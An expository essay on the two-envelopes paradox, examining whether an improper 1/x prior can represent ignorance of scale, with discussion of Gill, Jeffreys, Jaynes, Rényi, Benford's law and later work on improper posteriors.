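# Can an improper prior be the right model of ignorance about scale?

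## The two-envelopes problem and what it means to know nothing about an amount

The two-envelopes problem is a puzzle in probability theory. Two indistinguishable envelopes contain money, one twice as much as the other. You pick one at random and, before opening it, can swap it for the other. A short calculation gives the other envelope an average value of 5/4 of the amount in yours, so you should swap. But the same calculation applies after the swap, so you should swap back, and so on indefinitely.

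Nobody thinks this is good advice, but the mistake is hard to find. The central calculation would be correct for someone who knew absolutely nothing about the amounts, if probability theory could represent such ignorance.

The puzzle comes from a bet over who owns the cheaper necktie, which the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik described in a book of recreational mathematics. It may also come from a problem by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger that J. E. Littlewood passed on in 1953.

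### The argument for switching

The statistician Gill (2021), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, sets out the argument in twelve steps. In condensed form they run:

1. Call the amount in your envelope A.
2. A is the smaller amount with probability 1/2 and the larger with probability 1/2.
3. The other envelope holds either 2A or A/2.
4. It holds 2A if yours is the smaller amount.
5. It holds A/2 if yours is the larger.
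6. So it holds 2A with probability 1/2 and A/2 with probability 1/2.
7. Its expected value (its average, weighted by probability) is therefore (1/2)(2A) + (1/2)(A/2) = 5A/4.
8. This is more than A, so on average you gain by swapping.
9. Having swapped, you can call the new amount B and reason in the same way.
10. You conclude that you should swap back.
11. A rational person will therefore swap for ever.
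12. Opening either envelope seems more rational than that, which is a contradiction.

Let X be the smaller of the two amounts, so that the envelopes hold X and 2X, and let B still be the amount in the envelope you did not choose. Steps 1 to 5 are harmless, and steps 9 to 12 only repeat the earlier reasoning until it becomes absurd, so the steps to examine are 6, 7 and 8.

Step 6 looks like a restatement of step 2, but it can be a much stronger claim. Step 2 concerns your pick before you consider any particular amount. Step 6, on the reading that most probabilists prefer, says that the chances stay even *whatever* amount you imagine finding. Suppose you know that X is 1, 2 or 4 dollars, with probability 1/3 each. Then four amounts could be in your envelope:

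| Amount in your envelope | Probability | What the other envelope holds | Average gain from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/6 | $2 for certain | +$1 |
| $2 | 1/3 | $1 or $4, evenly | +$0.50 |
| $4 | 1/3 | $2 or $8, evenly | +$1 |
| $8 | 1/6 | $4 for certain | −$4 |

Step 2 is true here, but step 6 is false because $1 must be the smaller amount and $8 must be the larger. Weighted by their probabilities, the gains from switching sum to zero, because the rare loss at $8 offsets the gains at all the smaller amounts.

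Gill reports that philosophers more often read step 7 as an attempt to calculate the overall average of B, without assuming any particular amount. On that reading the probabilities are correct, but the formula uses the letter A for two different averages. In the example, your envelope holds 7/3 dollars on average when it is the smaller one and 14/3 when it is the larger. Gill thinks there is no way to tell which calculation the argument's imaginary author had in mind, so no single step is at fault, but steps 6 and 7 cannot both be correct.

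Gill then calls that verdict hasty, because steps 6 and 7 would both be right for a certain kind of reasoner.

### Priors, proper and improper

A *prior* is the set of weights a person puts on the possible values of a quantity before taking account of the data, and a *posterior* is the set of weights afterwards. In the example above, the prior for X puts a weight of 1/3 on each of three values. Finding $2 in your envelope changes it to a posterior with a weight of 1/2 on each of X = 1 and X = 2.

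When the quantity can be any positive number, a *density* replaces the list of weights. A density is a curve over the possible values, and the area under it between two values is the weight of that range. A *quantile* is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. The *expected value* is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. Quantiles and expected values can differ greatly. Suppose an amount is $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The amount is at most $4 with probability 3/4, but its expected value is infinite, because there are infinitely many possible values and each adds $1 to the average.

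A prior is *proper* if its total weight is finite, so that dividing by the total gives probabilities that sum to one. It is *improper* if the total is infinite. No rescaling can make an infinite total equal one, so an improper prior is not a probability distribution.

It may seem odd that anyone would use such a thing. The reason is that Bayes' rule, the formula for getting from prior to posterior, often doesn't notice. The rule has two parts. First multiply the prior weight of each possible value by the probability which that value gave to the data. Then divide by the sum of all these products. Lindqvist and Taraldsen (2017), in *On the proper treatment of improper distributions*, write the rule as

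π(θ|x) = f(x|θ) π(θ) / f(x),

where θ is the unknown quantity, x the data, π(θ) the prior and f(x) the sum (or integral) of the products. The recipe works whenever f(x) is greater than zero and less than infinity, and what comes out is then always a proper distribution, whether or not a proper one went in. The textbook proof of the rule assumes a proper prior, so this is a fact about the arithmetic and not yet a justification. Lindqvist and Taraldsen call it "the obvious excuse" for using improper priors.

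For the envelopes, one improper prior gives weight 1 to every power of two as a possible value of X, the smaller amount: ..., 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4, 8, .... Its total weight is infinite. If you open your envelope and find $8, either X is 8 and you picked the smaller amount, or X is 4 and you picked the larger. Each of these values has prior weight 1 and gives your observation a probability of 1/2, so each product is 1/2. Every other value of X gives your observation probability zero. The products sum to 1, so the posterior is proper, with probability 1/2 on X = 8 and 1/2 on X = 4.

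So the other envelope holds $16 or $4 with equal probability, and its expected value is $10, or 5/4 of $8. The same is true at every other power of two. There is no smallest or largest amount that would reveal whether the other envelope holds more or less, so steps 6 and 7 hold exactly as written.

The rule cannot be applied to some data. Suppose you keep your envelope shut and a reliable friend tells you only that yours is the smaller amount. That message has probability 1/2 whatever the value of X, so the products of prior and likelihood sum to infinity and cannot be normalized. Lindqvist and Taraldsen treat the posterior as undefined in this case.

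### The totally ignorant Bayesian

A Bayesian uses probabilities to represent degrees of belief and revises them by Bayes' rule. Gill imagines a Bayesian who knows only that X is positive. Gill argues that if she knows nothing else about X, then she knows nothing else about cX for any positive number c, such as 2X or X/100. If her ignorance of X and of 2X is the same, then seeing A gives her no clue whether she is holding X or 2X, which is step 6.

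Suppose next that probabilities can express what she knows. Then the weights that express ignorance of X must be the same as those that express ignorance of cX, for any positive c. Only a density proportional to 1/x meets this requirement, called *scale invariance* (the next section derives this), and that density is improper. The power-of-two prior is a discrete counterpart, unchanged when you double X but not when you triple it.

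The 1/x density supports the argument for switching. *The Two-envelope Problem* (2015) calculates the average gain from swapping for improper priors with density proportional to 1/xⁿ. For n = 1, the gain is a quarter of the amount you see, whatever that amount is, so the expected value of the other envelope is again 5A/4. For n = 2, the gain is zero, and for larger n you lose on average by swapping. So not every improper prior produces the paradox.

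There is also a reason to choose 1/x. *The two envelopes probability paradox* (2012) observes that the puzzle mentions no scale, so the sum could be a penny or millions. It finds the prior appropriate for that reason, but then notes that the prior's total is infinite.

No probability distribution has this density, so a probability theorist will say that the ignorant Bayesian has no prior and that the discussion ends there. Gill, who is a probabilist, agrees that conventional theory goes no further, but he thinks the question is still open. Physicists keep inventing structures that mathematics doesn't yet contain, and some of these turn out to work and are later given a rigorous basis. If the standard framework has no object that represents total ignorance, one could equally well see that as "a defect of standard probability theory".

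The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, after whom many statisticians name the 1/x prior, took a similar view decades earlier. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) reports that he considered it a mere convention to give probability one to an event that is certain, and thought infinity might be more convenient when expressing ignorance over an infinite range. Robert and colleagues object that giving infinite probability to every event with an infinite range severely limits what the theory can do. Under the 1/x prior, for example, the weights above and below one dollar are both infinite, so the prior gives no basis for judging either range more likely, or even for judging them equally likely.

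Gill's remark is a suggestion, not a proof. It has force only if someone could be totally ignorant, and only if weights on amounts are the right way to describe that ignorance. Gill doesn't use it to defend perpetual swapping, and blames step 8 when the person is *almost* totally ignorant.

### The unit, the ratio and the constant

Three different numbers in this story are arbitrary in some sense, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

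Changing the unit of measurement from dollars to cents doesn't change anyone's beliefs about an amount. If you think the median is $10, you also think it is 1,000 cents. Scale invariance requires much more. You must hold the same beliefs about the *number* of dollars as about the *number* of cents, so that the range from 1 to 10 dollars gets the same weight as the range from 1 to 10 cents. Most people know something about money, so their beliefs would not meet this requirement.

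The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that two completely ignorant people who use different units are in the same state of knowledge and must therefore use the same prior. Norton (2008) replies in *Ignorance and Indifference* that they do know how their units relate. If one measures a time in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the first number will be a sixtieth of the second. Norton grants that ignoring such a small difference is plausible, but that presumption is weaker than a perfect symmetry.

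*Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) considers a version of the argument for swapping that uses A, the amount in your envelope, as the unit. Your envelope then always holds 1, and the other holds 2 or 1/2, for an average of 1.25. That arithmetic is correct, and it needs no improper prior. But if the envelopes hold $10 and $20, the unit is $10 when you would gain by swapping and $20 when you would lose, so a gain of one unit and a loss of half a unit are both $10. Ackermans attributes the error to the rule that you should choose by comparing averages in such a unit. The argument is therefore persuasive partly for reasons that have nothing to do with ignorance of scale.

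The player knows from the rules of the game that one envelope holds twice as much as the other. Gill points out that another factor would do just as well, provided it is large enough to make swapping look attractive. With a ratio of 3, step 7 gives (1/2)(3A) + (1/2)(A/3) = 5A/3. But the ratio matters to the choice of prior. A player who wants step 6 to hold only for a ratio of 2 can use the power-of-two prior, while one who wants it to hold for every ratio needs the prior 1/x.

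The remaining number is the constant in front of an improper prior. A proper prior has no such freedom, because its total must be one. With an infinite total there is nothing to fix the constant, and 1/x, 7/x and 0.001/x are equally good versions of the same prior. Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2016), in *Conditional probability and improper priors*, build this into their definitions. For them the basic object is the whole family of weightings that differ only by a positive factor. The probability of one event given another is a ratio of two weights from any member of the family, as long as the weight of the event you condition on is neither zero nor infinite, and in the ratio the factor cancels. In the example with $8, a weight of 7 on every power of two would have given products of 7/2 and 7/2, and the same even posterior. (The cancelling can fail when two hypotheses come with separate priors,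 each with its own constant.)

Changing the unit does not change the constant c in a density of the form c/x. If the density for the number of dollars x is 7/x, the density for the number of cents y is 7/y. Changing the unit does change the constant in a flat density, since a weight of 1 for each dollar becomes a weight of 1/100 for each cent.

### Four views of the ignorant Bayesian

There are four main positions on how to describe her beliefs. Taraldsen and Lindqvist would extend probability theory to allow infinite totals, which makes the 1/x prior a legitimate description. Others keep the total at one and give up countable additivity, the axiom that the probability that some event in a sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. A third group holds that every real state of belief is a proper prior, so nobody is ever totally ignorant and 1/x is at best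 shorthand for a very spread-out distribution. Norton accepts that complete ignorance is a real state but denies that it is a probability distribution, because a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every proposition that could be true or false, including "X is 1" and "X is 1 or 2".

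## Why ignorance of scale gives the 1/x prior, and why no probability distribution can match it

Under scale invariance, the range from a to b gets the same weight as the range from ca to cb, for any positive factor c.

Suppose the weights come from a density f. A very short range that starts at x and has width h weighs about f(x)h. After multiplication by c, the range starts at cx, has width ch and weighs about f(cx)ch. If the two weights are equal, then

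f(x) = c f(cx).

At x = 1 this gives f(c) = f(1)/c. Since c can be any positive number, the density has to be k/x, where k is a constant.

The weight of the range from a to b is then k ln(b/a), where ln is the natural logarithm, so it depends only on the ratio of the endpoints. The ranges from 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on each weigh about 2.3k. There are infinitely many of them, so their total weight is infinite. The ranges from 0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1 and so on toward zero also have infinite total weight.

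Multiplying x by c adds ln c to ln x, so rescaling an amount shifts its logarithm along the line. The weights must therefore stay the same under every shift. If we cut a stretch of the log line into n equal pieces, we can shift any piece onto any other, so each has 1/n of the weight. This makes weight proportional to length, so the prior is flat in ln x. This version of the argument doesn't assume that a density exists, only that bounded stretches of the log line have finite weight.

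Gill wonders why so many well-known authors concluded that X must have a flat prior, when it is log X that must. A flat prior on X doesn't even support the argument for switching, because step 6 requires your amount to be equally likely to be the smaller or the larger. Doubling the amounts near $5 gives amounts near $10, but spreads them over twice as many dollars. So if you find $10, the odds are 2 to 1 that yours is the smaller amount.

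### Jeffreys's and Jaynes's arguments

Jeffreys adopted Laplace's rule that the prior should be flat for a quantity that can be any real number, and flat in the logarithm for a quantity that must be positive. Robert and colleagues report that Jeffreys's main argument for the second part, which Lhoste had already given in 1923, was based on powers of the quantity. Some ways of measuring the charge of an electron give e, and others give e². If your prior for a charge x is k/x, then your prior for its square y is k/(2y), which has the same form. If your prior for x is flat, your prior for y is proportional to 1/√y, so you have to choose whether the flat prior applies to x or to y.

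The argument assumes that powers are the transformations that matter. Robert and colleagues point out that other transformations between positive quantities do change the form of the prior. They concede that a physicist has some reason to favor powers, which have meaningful units, over something like an arctangent.

Jeffreys had another argument, which they call indefensible. He compared the weight that a density proportional to xⁿ puts below some number a with the weight it puts above a. If n is greater than −1, the weight below is finite and the weight above is infinite, whatever a is. If n is less than −1, it's the other way round. Both are infinite only when n = −1, which leaves their ratio undetermined. This works better as an objection to the other powers than as a defense of 1/x. If n is greater than −1, for example, you are certain that the quantity exceeds any number you name, which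 is hardly ignorance. But the undetermined ratio you get from 1/x doesn't describe a state of belief either.

Jeffreys doesn't seem to have worried much about priors being improper. Lindley, who attended his lectures in 1946–47, says in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2009) that an improper prior was good enough for Jeffreys if it gave a sensible posterior.

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) sought a firmer basis and started from a rule that is hard to dispute. If you have the same prior information in two problems, you should assign the same prior probabilities in both. Suppose two people observe the same random events, which arrive at an unknown average rate, using watches that run at different speeds. If the first calls the rate λ, the second calls it qλ. Let f and g be their respective prior densities. Because they are watching the same process,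 their weights for any range of rates must agree, so f(λ) = q g(qλ). Neither knows anything about the time scale, so they have the same prior information, and f and g must be the same function. That gives f(λ) = q f(qλ), the equation from the start of this section, and the prior is 1/λ.

Jaynes called this the method of transformation groups. You look for the changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one, and require the prior to stay the same under them. He stressed that the indifference is between *problems*, whereas the older principle of indifference relied on a feeling that certain events were equally likely.

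Norton's objection, that the two people know how their units relate, applies to the claim that they have the same information. The mathematics also has a gap, because an improper prior is defined only up to a constant factor. Two people therefore have the same improper prior whenever their densities f and g are proportional, and every power of λ meets this condition. A flat prior, for example, gives the range from 2 to 4 twice the weight of the range from 1 to 2 in any units.

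Jeffreys's argument closes this gap because 1/x is the only power of x that keeps its form when you square the quantity. The two-envelopes problem also closes it, because the player has to weigh "mine is the smaller amount" against "mine is the larger" under a single prior, with the same constant for both.

Jaynes also corrected Jeffreys on a point that matters for the envelopes. The 1/x rule applies to *scale parameters*, not to every positive quantity. A scale parameter sets the size of the data, so the data divided by it always have the same distribution. The smaller amount X is a scale parameter because A/X is 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever X is. For a positive quantity that doesn't follow the rule, suppose μ can be any real number and you have a flat prior for it. If you define a positive quantity θ by μ = θ − 1/θ, your prior for θ has to be proportional to 1 + 1/θ², not 1/θ.

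He granted that no real problem has the full symmetry, since going from the size of an atom to the size of the galaxy changes every earthly problem. But he thought the form 1/x still holds over whatever range you are ignorant about, and that dismissing complete ignorance as unreal would be as absurd as rejecting Euclidean geometry because there are no physical points.

### Guesses about guesses

You can arrive at 1/x using only proper distributions at each step. Suppose you think an amount is around $100, but you aren't sure about the $100, so you give it its own distribution, centered on another guess that you aren't sure about either. *Infinite hierarchies and prior distributions* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2001) works out what happens to your beliefs about the original amount as the number of guesses goes to infinity.

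In the simplest case, the quantity at each level is the one above it multiplied by an independent random factor, so its logarithm is a sum of independent random steps. If the steps average zero (and meet some mild conditions), the sum approximately follows a bell curve that gets wider with every level. After many levels, any fixed range lies near the top of the curve, where it is almost flat. In the limit, the density is therefore flat in the logarithm, which makes it proportional to 1/x in the quantity x itself, whatever the exact distribution of the factors.

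For example, let the top-level guess be $1 and let the steps be normally distributed with standard deviation 1. After 100 levels, the density of ln x at $1,000 is 79% of its value at $1. After 10,000 levels, it is 99.8%. This ratio approaches 1 as levels are added, but the probability that the amount is between $1 and $1,000 falls towards zero. That probability is about a quarter after 100 levels and 3% after 10,000.

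The condition that the steps average zero matters because if they drift up or down, the limit is generally some other power of x. It is easy to introduce a drift by accident. For example, if each quantity has an exponential distribution (a standard skewed distribution on the positive numbers) whose mean is the quantity at the level above, the averages don't drift, but the logarithms drift by about −0.58 per level. Roberts and Rosenthal's formula then gives a density of roughly 1/x^1.46. If each quantity instead sets the *rate* (one over the mean) of the one below, the drifts cancel in pairs and the limit is 1/x.

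Roberts and Rosenthal defend the condition by arguing that a drift would show a bias towards one end of the scale. That's reasonable, but it reintroduces symmetry as an assumption. The hierarchy explains why many different ways of being very unsure lead to the same prior. It doesn't show that someone with no view about symmetry would have to arrive at that prior.

### If only doubling has to leave beliefs alone

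The argument for switching needs much less than full scale invariance. Step 6 holds at every amount only if X and 2X have the same prior, and Gill shows that this condition is also sufficient.

Doubling is a shift of fixed length on the log line, so you can put any pattern of weights on the amounts from $1 up to $2 and repeat it in every doubling above and below. For instance, $1 could have weight 3 and $1.50 weight 1. The amounts $2, $4, 50 cents and so on would then also have weight 3, and $3, $6, 75 cents and so on would have weight 1. This prior is very different from 1/x, but it makes the odds even at every amount you could find. The power-of-two prior is the special case with all the weight at the start of each doubling.

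Adding a second factor usually removes this freedom. Gill gives the example of 2 and e (about 2.718). Thirteen doublings multiply an amount by 8,192, and dividing by e nine times divides it by about 8,103, so doing both multiplies it by about 1.011. A prior that is unchanged by each step is also unchanged by the combination. Other combinations give factors arbitrarily close to 1, which are arbitrarily small shifts on the log scale, and a prior unchanged by such shifts must be flat on that scale.

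A player who wants even odds at every amount, and the same beliefs about the number of dollars as about the number of cents, must use the 1/x prior. These two conditions involve the factors 2 and 100, which are enough because no power of 2 except 1 is a power of 100. The factors 4 and 8 would not be enough, because every combination of them is a power of 2.

### Why nothing proper qualifies

Suppose a positive quantity X has a scale-invariant probability distribution. Then P(X ≤ c) is the same for every positive c. But this probability must approach 0 as c shrinks towards zero, because X is positive, and approach 1 as c grows. A constant can't do both, so no probability distribution for X is scale-invariant.

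The proof still works if c takes only the values ..., 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4, ..., so it also rules out every proper prior that doubling leaves unchanged. It relies on countable additivity. Without it, the probability of X ≤ c could stay above some fixed positive number for every c, even though X is certain to be positive.

Gill's Theorem 1 is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the ratio between the amounts. Suppose two random amounts A and B are never equal and are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping them doesn't change their joint distribution. Then A can't be independent of whether A is smaller than B.

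Assume first that the expected values are finite. In the cases where A is the larger, its average is obviously higher than B's:

E(A | A > B) > E(B | A > B).

By exchangeability, the average of B when B is the smaller equals the average of A when A is the smaller. So

E(A | A > B) > E(A | A < B).

The average of A therefore depends on whether A is the larger or the smaller, and the two can't be independent.

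If the expected values are infinite, the proof compares infinity with infinity. Gill avoids this by replacing both amounts with their arctangents. The arctangent increases from 0 towards π/2 as its argument goes from 0 to infinity, so the amounts stay in the same order and their averages are finite. The proof then works for arctan A and arctan B. It shows that arctan A depends on which amount is smaller, so A does too.

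Independence is symmetric, so the odds must be uneven for some amounts. This is the first part of his Theorem 2, and it means that step 6 is false for every proper prior. For example, in the distribution with an infinite expected value from the previous section, X is $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, and so on. If you find $2, yours is certainly the smaller amount, but if you find any other amount, it is the smaller with probability 1/3.

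The theorem also gives the direction in which A is informative. For every a, A is at least as likely to exceed a when it is the larger amount as when it is the smaller, and for some a it is strictly more likely. The chance that yours is the smaller need not fall steadily as the amount rises. If X is either $1 or $4, then $1 and $4 must be the smaller amount and $2 and $8 must be the larger. The chance falls only on average, in that it is at least 1/2 over the amounts below any cutoff and at most 1/2 over the rest.

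Gill credits the general result to Samet, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *One Observation behind Two-Envelope Puzzles*, who don't assume exchangeability. They show that if two amounts are never equal and either could be the larger, then at least one of them carries information about the order. Suppose neither does, and pick any threshold a. Then

P(A ≥ a > B) = P(A > B) × [P(A ≥ a) − P(B ≥ a)],

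P(B ≥ a > A) = P(B > A) × [P(B ≥ a) − P(A ≥ a)].

The brackets have opposite signs and probabilities can't be negative, so both probabilities are zero and the threshold never falls between the two amounts. There is a fraction between any two different numbers, so if none ever falls between A and B, they must be equal. This last step adds up infinitely many zero probabilities, and Samet and colleagues note that it is the only place where they need countable additivity.

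They also connect this to a guessing game by Thomas Cover. Someone writes down two different numbers and shows you one of them at random, and you have to guess whether it is the larger. You can choose a threshold at random, by a method that gives every interval some chance of containing it, and say "larger" if the number you see is at or above the threshold. If the threshold falls between the two numbers, you are certain to be right, and otherwise you are right half the time. So you win more than half the time, whatever the numbers are, which would be impossible if seeing one number gave you no information about their order.

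The game is also awkward for the ignorant Bayesian. She can agree that the threshold player has a better than even chance of guessing right for every pair of amounts, yet under her 1/x prior that chance is one half for every amount the player might see.

### The digits can have a scale-invariant distribution

One part of X, its significand, can have a distribution that is both scale-invariant and proper. X equals its significand, a number between 1 and 10, times a power of ten, so 350 and 0.035 both have the significand 3.5. The significand depends only on the fractional part of log₁₀ X. Rescaling X shifts this fractional part, which wraps around from 1 to 0 as if on a circle. A circle has a finite length, so a flat distribution on it is proper.

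This distribution gives Benford's law, which describes the first digits in many real-life lists of numbers. The first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30% for 1 and 5% for 9. Berger and Hill (2019) state in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* that the significant digits of a random quantity are scale-invariant if and only if they follow this law. The law holds even if we require only that the probability of a single first digit, such as 3, stays the same under every rescaling.

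Chenavier, Massé and Schneider (2015), in *Products of random variables and the first digit phenomenon*, prove that invariance under multiplication by a single factor forces Benford's law, provided the factor isn't a power of ten with a whole or fractional exponent. Invariance under doubling is therefore enough for Benford's law, although it doesn't force 1/x. One factor is enough because multiplying by ten doesn't change the digits, so ten already serves as a second factor.

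Benford's law does not provide a proper prior for complete ignorance, because it leaves out the order of magnitude, which is the source of the infinite weight. If you restrict the 1/x density to amounts between $1 and $10, the digits follow the law exactly, even though you know the amount to within a factor of ten. Whether a proper distribution follows the law also depends on the base, and Chenavier and colleagues show that no random quantity follows it in every base at once.

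### The truncated 1/x prior

The obvious compromise is to keep the density 1/x between a lower limit ε and an upper limit M, and set it to zero elsewhere. The area under the curve is then ln(M/ε). Dividing by this gives a proper prior with density

1 / (x ln(M/ε)) for x between ε and M,

which is the *truncated 1/x prior*.

With limits of one cent and one million dollars, ln(M/ε) is about 18.4, and each of the eight factors of ten in the range has probability 1/8. If X has this prior, an amount between two cents and a million dollars is equally likely to be the smaller or the larger of the two. An amount below two cents must be the smaller, and one above a million dollars must be the larger. The probability of finding an amount in either of these outer ranges is ln 2 / ln(M/ε), or 3.8%.

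Widening the limits makes this probability as small as you like, so a proper prior can make step 6 almost true. (By Gill's Theorem 3, any proper prior that does so must be almost unchanged by doubling.) But the probability shrinks very slowly. It falls to 1% only when the largest possible value of X is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times the smallest.

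## The view that probability theory should be widened to admit infinite measures

Standard probability theory rests on axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. They require that no event has negative weight, that the weights of mutually exclusive events add up (even over an infinite sequence), and that the total weight is one. The 1/x prior meets every requirement except the last. Someone who wants to keep this prior can therefore replace the last axiom with the weaker rule that the impossible event has weight zero, as Lindqvist and Taraldsen do. Ordinary probability distributions become the special case with a finite total, so existing results about them still hold.

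The case for this change is that scale invariance leads to exactly one density and Bayes' rule usually turns it into a proper posterior, so the only obstacle is the convention that total probability must equal one. Taraldsen and Lindqvist report that audience members often object to such a theory because improper priors are just limits of proper ones, so nobody needs them. They answer that real numbers are also limits of rational numbers, but we use them with their own axioms and seldom think about the rationals.

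The analogy only helps if infinite weights also have clear rules and a clear meaning. The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi proposed both in 1955.

### Rényi's conditional probabilities

Kolmogorov's theory starts with the probability of an event E and defines the probability of E given F as a ratio. Rényi started with the conditional probabilities. In the version he settled on by 1970, there is a family of events that you are allowed to condition on, and for each such event F there is an ordinary probability distribution, with total one. The family has to satisfy these rules:

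- If you can condition on F and on G, you can condition on "F or G".
- Some sequence of these events covers all the possibilities.
- You can't condition on the impossible event.
- If F is part of a larger event G in the family, then F has positive probability given G, and P(E given F) = P(E and F, given G) / P(F given G).

The last rule makes the distributions agree with each other. The rules do not require E to have an unconditional probability, and Rényi remarked that his theory contains cases where "ordinary probabilities are not defined at all". He credited the idea to Kolmogorov, who never published it.

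Rényi proved that every such family comes from a single system of weights w, which is unique except for a constant factor:

P(E given F) = w(E and F) / w(F), whenever w(F) is positive and finite.

(His 1955 axioms were more general and also allowed families that no single system of weights can generate.)

Under the 1/x prior, the range from a to b has weight ln(b/a). Given that X is between 1 and 1,000 dollars, the probability that it is between 10 and 100 dollars is ln 10 / ln 1,000 = 1/3. If you replace dollars with cents or any other unit throughout, the ranges are different sums of money but the answer is still 1/3. No proper prior gives the same answer in every unit. For example, the 1/x prior truncated at one cent and a million dollars gives 1/3 in dollars and in cents, but 1/2 in tenths of a cent, because part of the range from 1 to 1,000 then falls below the lower limit.

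You can also recover the weights from the conditional probabilities. The ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 are equally likely given that X is in one of them, so if the first has weight 1, the other two must as well. Continuing in both directions gives infinitely many ranges of weight 1, so the total is infinite. Taraldsen and Lindqvist stress that in Rényi's approach this infinite total doesn't have to be assumed, because it follows from statements about ordinary probabilities. They suggest that readers who distrust improper priors may find it easier to accept in this form.

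### Steps 6 and 7 become exactly true

Let A again be the amount in your envelope, and suppose you learn that A is between a and b dollars. If yours is the smaller amount, then X is between a and b. This case has weight ½ ln(b/a), where the ½ comes from your random pick. If yours is the larger amount, then X is between a/2 and b/2, and this case also has weight ½ ln(b/a). The total is finite, so Rényi's ratio applies, and the probability that you hold the smaller amount is 1/2.

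This is true however narrow the range is, which gives step 6, and the 5A/4 of step 7 follows.

The problem now lies in step 2 instead. Step 2 gives the event "mine is the smaller amount" a probability of 1/2 before you consider any particular amount, but that event and its opposite both have infinite weight, so the theory assigns neither a probability. You can still say that your pick was fair given that X is in some range of finite weight, such as $1 to $1,000. Under a proper prior, step 2 is always true and step 6 is always false.

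The theory gives no overall average gain from swapping, because calculating one would mean dividing by an infinite total. It supports the argument as far as step 7, but does not address step 8's assumption that a higher expected value is a reason to swap.

### Building statistics on infinite weights

In *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018), Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist develop a general theory of inference from these ideas. They start with one space of possibilities, with weights defined up to a constant factor. The unknown quantity and the data are both functions on this space. The prior consists of the weights that the space gives to values of the unknown quantity, and conditioning on the data gives the posterior. Bayes' rule is then a theorem that covers improper priors too, so using it with them needs no separate justification.

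The posterior is proper whatever you observe exactly when the potential data can be divided into a sequence of sets that each have finite weight. The amount in your envelope meets this condition under the 1/x prior, since the ranges $1 to $2, $2 to $4 and so on each have weight ln 2. A yes-or-no answer never meets it when the total weight is infinite, because at least one of the two answers must have infinite weight. So when your friend told you only that yours was the smaller amount, you had no posterior in Lindqvist and Taraldsen's version of the theory, which doesn't allow improper ones.

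Taraldsen and colleagues later admitted posteriors with an infinite total. They argue that if an infinite total can describe your uncertainty before you see the data, it can also describe it afterwards. They define the posterior by first conditioning on an event of finite weight, which makes everything an ordinary probability, and then updating on the data. They prove that the results for all such events fit together into a single system of weights, again unique up to a factor. Under this definition, the friend's message does give a posterior for X, which is the 1/x prior again. That seems right, since the message contains no information about the size of X.

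Their main example is a process that produces events at an unknown average rate λ, with prior 1/λ. The probability of seeing no events for a time t is e^(−λt), so if you see none the posterior weights are

e^(−λt) / λ.

The total is still infinite, because very low rates already had infinite weight and make a quiet period almost certain. But you have learned something about the rate. Suppose the quiet period lasted one day. Given that the rate is between 0.1 and 10 events a day, the probability that it is below 1 rises from 50% to 88%. Given that the rate is between 0.001 and 0.1, the probability that it is below 0.01 rises only from 50% to 51%, because a day is too short to tell such low rates apart.

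Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2017) conclude in *Improper posteriors are not improper* that an improper posterior shows only that you may need more data, not that the prior was wrong. If you keep watching and have seen one event by the end of the fourth day, the posterior is 4e^(−4λ), which is proper and has a mean of a quarter of an event per day. You get the same posterior whether you update once on all four days of data or update the first day's improper posterior on the data from the other three.

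All this gives the ignorant Bayesian a consistent way to reason with 1/x, but it doesn't show that 1/x expresses her ignorance. Taraldsen and colleagues call it a mistake to see improper priors as representing ignorance, since every prior contains information. With the 1/x prior, for example, she would put the odds at 2 to 1 against the amount being between $10 and $100, given that it is between $1 and $1,000. In *Improper priors and improper posteriors* (2022), Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist describe an assumption of symmetry, which typically leads to an improper prior, as a form of *knowledge*. On this view, someone who uses 1/x knows something about scale, namely that no scale is special.

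### A collection of amounts instead of one

In *On Bayes' Theorem for Improper Mixtures*, McCullagh and Han (2011) interpret improper priors within standard probability theory. They keep all of Kolmogorov's axioms, including the total probability of one, and treat an improper prior as a recipe for a random collection of values rather than a single random value.

A Poisson process scatters points at random so that the average number of points in any range equals the weight of that range, and the counts in separate ranges are independent. With the density 1/x, there are on average ln 10, or about 2.3, points between $1 and $10, and the same average between $10 and $100. There are infinitely many points in all, but the random collection has an ordinary probability distribution.

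Let each point be the smaller amount in its own two-envelopes game. Before observing anything, you choose a range of data in which you expect finitely many cases, such as the games where the chosen envelope holds between $8 and $16. There are 0.69 such games on average. McCullagh and Han prove that, given the data in the range, the unknown values behind them are independent, and each follows the posterior that Bayes' rule gives with the improper prior. It follows within standard probability theory that the chosen envelope in each of these games holds the smaller amount with probability 1/2.

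They also describe an improper prior as a sum of infinitely many proper priors, which could come from experts who contradict one another. For the 1/x prior, one expert could be certain that the amount is between $1 and $10, another that it is between $10 and $100, and so on, each with a 1/x prior truncated to their range. Adding their densities without dividing by the number of experts gives a multiple of 1/x.

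McCullagh and Han acknowledge that their theorem is about infinitely many unknown values, each with its own data, so it doesn't guarantee good results by a standard that assumes only one. They suggest that a proper prior is suitable for a specific scientific problem, and an improper prior for a whole class of problems that share only their mathematical form. The envelope player has a specific problem involving one pair of envelopes, and the theorem applies to her only if she is willing to think of that pair as one of an infinite collection.

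Harremoës (2025), in *Improper Priors via Expectation Measures*, uses the same processes but takes the expected number of observations in a range, rather than probability, as the basic measure of uncertainty. This number can be infinite, and it becomes a probability only when you know that there will be exactly one observation.

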